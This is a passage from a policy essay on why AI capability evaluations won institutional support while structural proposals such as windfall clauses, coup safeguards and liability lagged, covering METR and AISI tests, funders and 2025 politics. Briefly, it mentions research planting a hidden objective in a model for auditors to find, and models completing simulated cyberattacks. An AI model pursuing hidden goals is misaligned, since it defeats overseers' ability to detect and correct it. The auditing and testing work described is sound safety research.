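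This is a reasonable account of why power grabs lacked official sponsors, but the case cannot also count as evidence for it, because the extra condition was chosen to repair the simple version after it failed. Independent support would have to come from other fields, for example whether intelligence agencies willingly fund research into abuses by intelligence agencies.

### Was the security frame worth it?

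Supporters of a security framing can point to money and access. Britain's institute started with far more money than the known grants for work on power concentration, and it has tested unreleased models. The framing may also have protected the American institute from a new administration that disliked the word "safety". But the timing weakens part of this case, because Britain's money came in 2023 under the name of safety, and *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* notes that the American institute had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before the name change. The 2026 restrictions are better evidence, because Anthropic agreed to consult the government on future models only after export controls had shut down its best models.

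Policies meant for one country's security can also help others. If American companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, terrorists will find it harder to steal them too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to biological weapons, where states first gave up their own programmes for national reasons and then negotiated a treaty. On this view, national security policies could be a step towards the international institutions that governments have so far refused to build.

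Critics worry that a focus on security leaves out some harms, and about who controls the work that remains. Secret tests of hacking ability, for example, do not help someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the change as a turn towards military uses of AI and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

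Treating AI as a national security issue can even block safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against regulating American companies. The fear of China that justified controls on chips also becomes a reason to let domestic developers move faster.

Secrecy could also hide political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the administration finished its framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders would struggle to find out. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. It wants Congress to make that power temporary,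 require the government to disclose its use, and let courts and Congress overturn it.

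## Did evaluations win because they can be measured?

The National Security Agency keeps its tests of AI models' hacking skills secret, but they still give officials a result to compare with a limit. Most structural proposals provide no such result. Ease of measurement probably helped evaluations find an institutional home, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some things that are easy to measure have no institutional home.

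The hypothesis is that organisations adopt work that a small technical team can finish in weeks or months, score as a number or as a pass or fail, compare with earlier results, and report to someone who can use the result without redoing the work. A proposal that meets all four conditions and still has no institutional home would count against the hypothesis, as would one that found a home without meeting them.

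### From a test to the prime minister

One of the best-known scores is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. METR has paid human experts to do most of these tasks, so it knows roughly how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Testing one model usually takes at least a week or two.

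METR also studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and that work shows how far a score can travel.

1. **Test.** From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It compared how fast the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen before and after October 2025.
2. **Score.** Progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
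3. **Company threshold.** Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her.
4. **Government report.** On 30 November, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a letter from its leaders to the prime minister. They warned that using AI to develop AI could greatly speed up progress in 2027, Inc. Russia reported.

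These steps are more loosely connected than they appear in the list. Cotra gave her own reading of the policy, not Anthropic's. The letter drew on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, and it may have relied less on METR's figure than on the companies' own, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August. Still, at each step somebody could use a number without having run the test that produced it.

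A company's profits are easy to measure too. Alphabet's are already high enough to trigger payments under the proposed windfall clause, but Alphabet has not signed one, so it owes nothing under it. Although the clause relies on a measurable quantity, it has no threshold that binds anybody and no official to receive the result.

Safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs succeed when no coup happens, but mature democracies almost never have coups anyway. A team could work for ten years, see no coup, and still not know whether it had made any difference.

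Some parts of the power-grab problem can be tested, though. When Samuel Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model, each team of investigators either found it or did not. Companies were already paying for that kind of research to catch goals that models pick up by accident. By contrast, no agency is responsible for dividing command of military robots to prevent a coup, and no test would show how well the division worked. This difference within a single proposal is fairly good evidence that evaluations won because they can be measured, though companies also had less to fear from research on accidental goals than from limits on their own executives.

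### Harm without a faulty model

Evaluations suit some kinds of danger better than others. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) developed the distinction between accidents, misuse and structure that also appears in Dafoe's slides. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. In structural risk, the situation pressures even careful, well-meaning people to make dangerous choices.

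Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent view is that this helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the danger, "accident" or "misuse" describes it well. If the danger would have stayed about the same, its cause is structural. They complain that thinking only about accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes, when governments might do more good by intervening earlier.

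Their example of a longer chain is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking about cutting the self-driving unit.

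A test of the vision system alone would have missed the problem. A test of the whole car might have found the disabled brake, but it would not have removed the pressure that led engineers to disable it. The crash was both an accident and the result of bad incentives, so the categories overlap. The three categories are more useful for finding what caused a disaster than for classifying it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not involve any faulty model. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, these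 systems could keep running with much less reason to serve people.

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the paid work in a country, and each one does exactly what its owner asks. The government now depends on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. People can still vote, but strikes no longer work, and officials lose little by ignoring the public. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to faster rivals. Every model could pass every safety test while people gradually lost their influence.

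People might notice and use the government to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also warn that redistribution could shift the problem from the economy to the state. If most people lived on government payments funded by AI wealth, they would depend on the government for their income and lose the economic power they had over it as taxpayers. This concern applies to the public wealth funds that Sanders and OpenAI proposed, although officials would have less leverage if the payments were fixed in law.

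Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, because companies may struggle to pay for ever more AI if their customers have lost their incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of disempowerment, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that many of these lack an outside reference point. METR, by contrast, can compare a model with a human expert on the same task. If AI made 30% of major corporate decisions, nobody could yet say whether that was harmless or close to irreversible.

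### A scorecard for AI rules

In April 2026 a forum post tried to measure the rules themselves. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, compared 21 laws, company policies, voluntary frameworks and international declarations with 29 types of risk in eight groups. Franklin chose the documents for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI, and scored how each one dealt with each risk:

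- 0: the document does not mention the risk.
- 1: it mentions the risk, perhaps in a preamble, but requires and recommends nothing specific.
- 2: it contains specific requirements or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs specific provisions with enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licensing.

The average score across all 609 combinations was 0.64. When Franklin combined the results into the eight broader groups, 58% of the scores were 0 and 2% were 3. The 3s came almost entirely from two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Company policies scored highest on the subjects that evaluations cover.

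| Risk group | Average of all 21 documents | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On a 0–3 scale, the EU's AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, lower than either company policy in both areas. The Act has penalties that the companies' policies lack, but the scores combine how much a document covers with whether anybody enforces it.

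The scores are rough. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them, so others can check the judgements, but did not report that a second person scored the documents. The post doesn't identify which versions of the companies' policies it scored. Averaging the scores treats the step from silence to a mention as equal to the step from a provision to an enforceable one, which is hard to justify. Franklin counted company policies as voluntary, although California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the policies they publish. The sample contains only documents about AI or digital services, which excludes unemployment benefits, so a low economic score doesn't mean that a worker who loses a job to AI has no protection.

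The broad pattern probably survives these problems, because small changes in scoring could not close the gap between 2.3 and 0.3. Franklin does not think the pattern supports the measurability hypothesis, though it appears to at first, because labour displacement is measurable and hardly any of the documents deal with it. A statistical office could count people who lose their jobs to AI, even if it had to estimate the cause. Helping them would require labour ministries, schools and the welfare system to act together. Franklin concludes that governance "follows institutional capability" rather than the size of the risk. AI companies already ran safety tests, so writing those tests into a policy was easy.

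In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called regulators' lack of resources and skill the biggest practical obstacle to structural remedies within a country.

Existing capacity doesn't explain every case either. Labour ministries had staff and budgets long before the British government created its AI Safety Institute from almost nothing in 2023. A narrower version of Franklin's explanation fits better, namely that it matters whether one organisation can act on the result. A company that gets a worrying score can add safeguards or delay a release without anyone else's permission, but no single ministry can do the equivalent when AI reduces workers' share of national income.

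Measurability seems to help a proposal find an institutional home, but other cases also suggest that it is neither enough nor always necessary. The global cap on computing power would be measurable but has no institutional home, while the UN's scientific panel on AI received a mandate even though it produces reports rather than scores.

Evaluations may also be measurable partly because institutions adopted them. In 2018 Dafoe was still asking whether anybody could devise sensible measures of AI capabilities, and governments and companies have since spent a lot of money trying to develop them. Structural proposals might look easier to measure if sponsors had spent as much on them.

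### Good evidence, but for how long?

Supporters of evaluations can answer that governments had a good reason to favour them, because it is hard to write a sensible rule about a danger nobody has measured. When Anthropic announced Mythos, people disagreed about how much it changed. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI could help settle this because it had run the same tests of hacking skills since 2023. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

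AISI also used a harder test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. According to The Decoder, one version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but AISI reported that the later version also solved a second simulation, which no model had completed before. A model can become more dangerous between official releases, so a rule that requires only one test at launch may miss the change.

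Test results can become the basis for rules, though slowly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing to propose practices that might later inform formal standards. The institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

By then it was becoming hard to measure the newest models precisely. In January, a note from METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which it would fail half the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything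 METR can give it, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and an estimate from the fitted curve is little more than a guess.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

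These results support the technology writer Ramez Naam's complaint, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of real work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. Automatic marking also makes a task easier to train on, so scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness elsewhere. A successful simulated cyberattack is still a concern, but these limits are a reason to be careful about treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of somebody's job.

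New tests can also become obsolete almost immediately. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in just over five hours, and AISI said a model had solved the test on its first use (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). The network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one, but AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had measured.

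Testers also depend on companies and governments for access. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Britain also relies on companies to give it access to new models voluntarily. In September AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The minister later said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

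Governments have so far not lost interest in evaluations as the scores have become less reliable, which suggests that they did not support them only for reliable scores. AISI plans to run its newest tests on more companies' models. Its staff and budget may keep the work going, but alarming results also give ministers a reason to pay for more. Ease of measurement may therefore have mattered more in 2023, when governments were deciding what to set up, than it does now.

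### Measuring what happens outside the model

AISI has tried to look beyond individual models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British government announced up to £8.5 million for research on AI safety, including risks to society as a whole (Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). The programme's call for proposals asked for safety measures "beyond the models", in AISI's words. More than 300 applicants responded, and AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winners, which could each receive up to £200,000, for a total of up to £4 million.

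Some of the projects do study structural risk. One examines how AI agents might learn to compete or collude in games without being designed to, and another looks at risks AI creates across workplaces. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents that affect whole systems. Most of the others concern AI in a particular setting, such as hospitals, courts, telecom networks or self-driving cars. None of the 20 project titles mentions coups, concentrated power, profit sharing or compensation for disasters. The projects also received seed grants for about a year of work, which is too short to track how much influence people are losing.

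Companies have produced more regular measurements. The Anthropic Economic Index studies how people use Claude. In January 2026 it began measuring the skills of the user and the model, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal use (Anthropic 2026). The next report to change the method, in June, rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found that people delegated more in Claude Code, a programming tool, than in ordinary chats, by an average of 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more decisions on the same kinds of task.

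That comes close to one of the things Kulveit and colleagues want to track, the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Anthropic (2026) also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people. More than a third of them expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

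The survey cannot show how AI is affecting workers in general, and Anthropic says it is not representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey leaves out people who don't use Claude, including any who lost a job to it. Anthropic also chooses the questions and could stop publishing the answers.

Even with better data, no result from the index would oblige anyone to act. If the autonomy score rose from 3 to 4, no company would have to slow down and no ministry would have to respond. Franklin proposes that governments require companies to report AI-driven changes in their workforce above a set size, much as banks report large exposures to a single borrower. A government adopting this would have to decide how many jobs count as large, how a company should tell whether AI was the cause, and which ministry must act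 on the reports.

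## How much did funders decide?

A government that wanted Franklin's reporting rule would first need somebody to draft it. For much of the period since 2018, a few philanthropies paid many of the people in AI governance who might draft such rules. The philanthropies' funding choices could therefore explain why some proposals were ready for governments to use and others weren't.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was probably the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it recommended more than $200 million in grants across all its causes, from farm animal welfare to criminal justice, and committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, the Georgetown centre that later compared proposals for governing frontier AI.

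Open Philanthropy's share of all AI governance funding is hard to establish, because some funders publish only part of what they give. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group, sought money from most of the field's large donors. In 2025 he put Open Philanthropy's AI governance giving at more than $100 million a year. Tristan Williams, in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), guessed that total annual spending on AI safety was about $800 million, with a range of $400 million to $2 billion. If both are right, Open Philanthropy's governance grants made up about an eighth of all AI safety spending, or between 5% and 25% across Williams's range. Its share of governance funding must have been higher, but nobody seems to have published a reliable total.

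Other donors included Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on where to give, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute used its own funds for its 2024 calls for proposals on power concentration and global institutions. Governments started funding later but provided a lot of money for evaluations. Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023 roughly equaled a year of Open Philanthropy's governance giving at the 2025 rate.

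No published count seems to compare grants by subject before and after 2025, and a good one would be hard to produce. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists $2.5 million for "general support" to GovAI, the centre that published the windfall clause report. That money could have paid for work on profit-sharing, evaluations or anything else GovAI studied. Entries that specify a subject include both kinds of proposal. Open Philanthropy gave $358,850 for forecasts about tests that would serve as tripwires for dangerous capabilities, and $300,000 for work on AI safety standards. But it also gave $597,717 to a project on international AI governance in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

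### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, explained how it chose its grants in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). Its main concern was "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It wanted to support intermediate goals, such as a new regulation, that would make good outcomes from transformative AI more likely, but Muehlhauser found it hard to say which goals would do that.

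The difficulty was "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether achieving a goal would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser considered a hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also had a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, leaving a 30% chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit. A funder with a minimum return per dollar might then give the money to something else.

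Open Philanthropy concentrated on research into how AI might develop, training for people entering the field, and advice to governments. It also paid for research and advocacy on the few goals it had come to favour, such as better ways to assure that AI systems are reliable.

This approach puts some structural proposals at a disadvantage. For example, a safeguard against one kind of coup can make another kind easier, so a funder might reasonably doubt whether it would do more good than harm. But Muehlhauser did not rule out all structural proposals. He listed "O'Keefe et al. (2020)", probably the windfall clause report, among the work he had found helpful.

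His essay opens with an example of what philanthropy can achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the fate of its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then helped draft their bill. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The foundations' money mattered a great deal, but so did Carter's willingness to work on the legislation after the report was written.

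### Twelve ideas for Washington

By 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to name goals, which he listed in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He stressed that the list was his own opinion, not his employer's, and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail to implement it immediately. The table leaves out his call for more research on information security, which governments had funded long before.

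| Idea | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | The US issued a rule in January 2025 and withdrew it in May; it controlled two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Security features on advanced chips | A 2025 Senate bill proposed location checks |
| Tracking of chips and licences for large clusters | President Biden's 2023 order made companies report large clusters; President Trump revoked it |
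| Licences to develop frontier models | No compulsory US licence |
| Information security requirements | Binding in the EU |
| Testing requirements | Binding in the EU; voluntary in the US and UK |
| Public money for alignment and evaluation research | A British-led grant programme; $20 million for US safety research in 2023 |
| Antitrust protection for companies that cooperate on safety | No draft waiver as of 2025 |
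| Incident reporting | Binding in the EU and California |
| Clearer liability for developers | Revised product liability rules in the EU; a narrow California law |
| Rapid shutdown of large clusters | California's SB 1047 would have required a way to shut down models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it |

Several of Muehlhauser's ideas became binding, mostly in Europe and California, although he had written them for Washington. Others made little progress, so a place on a leading grantmaker's list was evidently not enough to get a policy adopted. The successes don't prove that he had much influence either, because none of the ideas was original to him, and any well-informed observer without money to give away might have chosen many of the same ones.

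Muehlhauser's list includes liability, so at least one influential grantmaker was sympathetic to that idea, but he deliberately left out new international institutions. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He preferred that the United States act first and then persuade other countries to join, as it had done with chip export controls.

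He mentioned neither the windfall clause nor AI-enabled power grabs. But he was choosing policies to reduce existential risk, which means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The windfall clause is a promise to share profits, which does little to reduce that risk, so its omission doesn't mean he rejected it.

### Green-Lowe's case for drafting and advocacy

Green-Lowe blamed funders for the lack of worked-out policies. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that they had kept paying for general research after the field knew enough to act, leaving many "orphaned" policies that nobody was drafting or promoting.

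He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Williams, who had worked for him at CAIP, thought five to one was more realistic. Williams also guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety money, or $20 million a year, went to direct lobbying, and was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%.

Green-Lowe listed the windfall clause first among the eleven orphans. He called it an excellent idea but complained that the 2020 report had no sample language for a company's charter or bylaws, and that nobody had written any since. He suggested that a volunteer find out which corporate documents needed amending, draft the amendment, and ask companies whether they would adopt it and, if not, why.

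Drafting can also uncover problems that general research misses. When CAIP presented its model bill, people kept asking which department would run the proposed safety office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) seemed a natural choice, but CAIP's staff learned from NIST employees that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a separate regulator.

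CAIP's bill also had a liability section. As Green-Lowe described it, the federal government could have sued developers whose models created major security risks, and groups of victims could have sued after suffering at least $1 billion in damage. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed near-miss damages, was on CAIP's board. CAIP was probably the closest thing in Washington to a funded advocate for catastrophic liability, although Green-Lowe's description of the bill did not include near-miss damages.

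CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for its staff of ten, while Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview and several other donors turned CAIP down. Its funding fell by more than half, and it closed.

Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favoured research because most of them had been researchers. Using public profiles, he estimated that five large funders had the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political ones. His method was rough. He counted somebody with about a year of political experience as 15% of an expert, for example. He also had a stake in the result, since most of these funders had just refused to support him. The imbalance is probably real, but it doesn't show why the funders decided as they did.

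His account also makes it harder to blame a lack of money for every proposal that nobody drafted. He says a useful bill can be three pages long and a $50 textbook can teach the drafting style. A windfall clause would take more work because it would have to address investors, evasion and weak legal remedies, but a few lawyers could probably have written a first version for much less than it cost to run CAIP for a year.

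### What his critics say

Some people familiar with the field told Williams that skilled, trustworthy advocates were scarcer than money. Most advocates already working on AI safety had more than ten years' experience, and he knew of no fellowship that trained new ones, while researchers had more than ten. Funders may have contributed to this shortage by paying for research fellowships but not advocacy ones, but Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider an application to start an advocacy fellowship.

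American tax law also discourages spending on advocacy. An ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), can spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely, but its donors could not deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Williams estimated that about 38% of American giving passes through foundations and other channels that cannot easily support such groups.

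These rules help explain why lobbying money was scarce, but not why nobody drafted a windfall clause. Such a clause is a private contract, not legislation, so a charity could pay a lawyer to draft one without lobbying. Charities may also publish research that favours a particular policy if they present the facts fairly.

Donors also have reputations to protect. A government-relations specialist who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal for money said that press coverage had tied AI safety groups to their funders and made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. Advocates might also make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, which Congress would be unlikely to repeal. Williams took these dangers seriously but thought staying out of politics would not prevent them, because AI was becoming a political issue anyway.

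CAIP's results gave donors further reason to hesitate. Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, and he would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms. Several people told Williams that CAIP's biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly, though he wasn't sure slower growth had been the obvious choice at the time. Two members of the founding team also left early. A participant in *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, an online discussion among donors, noted that lobbying is opaque, so it is hard to tell who is doing it well.

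In a refusal letter that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. Around the same time, it was supporting another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. So it was willing to fund advocacy, but it had high standards and judged that CAIP did not meet them.

Another objection is that most ideas should never be drafted. Green-Lowe agreed that researchers could reasonably propose five to ten times as many policies as they wrote up in full. He objected to spending five to ten times as much time on proposing as on drafting. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't settle which policies are worth drafting.

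### Refusals, missing applications and guesswork

Funders refused some applications. In the best-documented case, they turned down CAIP, a lobbying group, rather than a plan for one of the structural proposals. No public record seems to show a major funder refusing to pay for a draft windfall clause or a study of AI-enabled coups. Since rejected applications rarely become public, that is weak evidence that none did.

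In some cases, funders may have had few applications to refuse. Rose Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration in 2025 and said that private money was available, which suggests a shortage of applicants. The law student who studied the windfall clause's remedies problem stopped because of other research commitments, not because a donor had refused funding.

Applicants respond to invitations. When the Future of Life Institute asked for work on power concentration in 2024, it found 13 projects to support. A funder that never invites proposals on a subject can therefore discourage work on it without rejecting any proposals.

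It is harder to show that researchers avoided subjects because they guessed donors would not fund them. According to Green-Lowe, they did have to guess what donors wanted. Open Philanthropy published some criteria but said it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, scored applications from −5 to +5 and at one point funded those that averaged more than 2.9, but did not say what earned a high score. An applicant who cannot tell what a funder wants will probably imitate projects that have already won grants, which would favour familiar subjects. A survey could test this by asking researchers which ideas they had dropped and why, but none seems to exist.

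### Money from AI companies

AI companies also fund policy research, and they have a more direct interest in the findings. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, mainly on new ways to evaluate models. In 2026 OpenAI offered research grants alongside its own proposal for a public wealth fund.

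Companies can influence research without suppressing findings. If they fund evaluations but not studies of strict liability, researchers will produce more evaluations. Companies also decide who can test their unreleased models. A lawyer who studies liability can work without their permission but may have to find another funder.

Companies have sometimes paid for work that could cost them money. OpenAI paid for the windfall clause report when a windfall seemed distant.

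Philanthropists may have similar conflicts of interest. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that most big AI safety funders had invested in AI companies or had close ties to people who had, and that this would make them less willing to support work that slowed AI development. The commenter was not confident that such conflicts had hurt CAIP. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

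Ties to AI companies don't always determine what people support. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board in 2023 when he published a list of ideas that included licences, testing requirements and liability for companies like Anthropic, though he said he held no shares and received no pay. Tallinn was an early Anthropic investor, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP.

These conflicts could matter more now that Anthropic's listing makes it easier for its founders to turn the wealth they have pledged into grants. Under Sanders's 50% equity tax, a donor who had set aside $1 billion of Anthropic shares for charity could lose about half of them. The donor might sincerely believe that the tax would do more harm than good, but would still be badly placed to decide whether research on it deserved a grant.

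## Which proposals did the 2025 turn from safety to innovation strand?

Donors can fund the drafting of a bill, but they can't choose who will be in office when it is ready. If this political timing explains which proposals found an institutional home, ideas that did well in 2023 should have struggled after January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and several governments began to talk less about AI safety and more about growth.

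The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly independent "streams". In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often years before anybody asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power. Big changes happen when somebody joins all three, and they have to act quickly because the public loses interest and officials leave.

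In 2023, AI's risks were drawing political attention, but few policies to address them were fully worked out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that ChatGPT was still a novelty and that President Biden's worries grew after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. That March, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the letter did not explain how a government would enforce one. Luke Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas the next month, but none was ready to implement.

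The Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments with companies that already tested their own models. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that used an existing law, the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, to make developers report to the government. Because the order did not go through Congress, a later president could cancel it without Congress.

### What changed in 2025

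| When | What changed | What lost its place |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's AI order | Compulsory reporting of large training runs |
| February 2025 | The Paris summit turned to investment | Shared international thresholds for severe risks |
| July 2025 | The White House published its AI Action Plan | Federal guidance on misinformation and diversity in AI |
| From mid-2025 | Republicans in Washington tried to override state AI laws | Colorado's testing duties; Utah's transparency bill |
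| November 2025 | The European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act | Early safeguards for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit |

Some of this was visible in advance. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Repeals Biden's Executive Order on AI Development and Use*, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before the presidential election.

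The losses were also uneven. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for discussion at the next summit, but the Paris summit produced none. The Action Plan directed the US standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks but kept testing of frontier models for national-security dangers. Europe's delay, which became law in July 2026, gives companies until December 2027, instead of August 2026, to meet duties such as human oversight of hiring software. The separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their own timetable, so evaluations survived the turn largely intact in both the United States and Europe.

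### Licensing had already stalled

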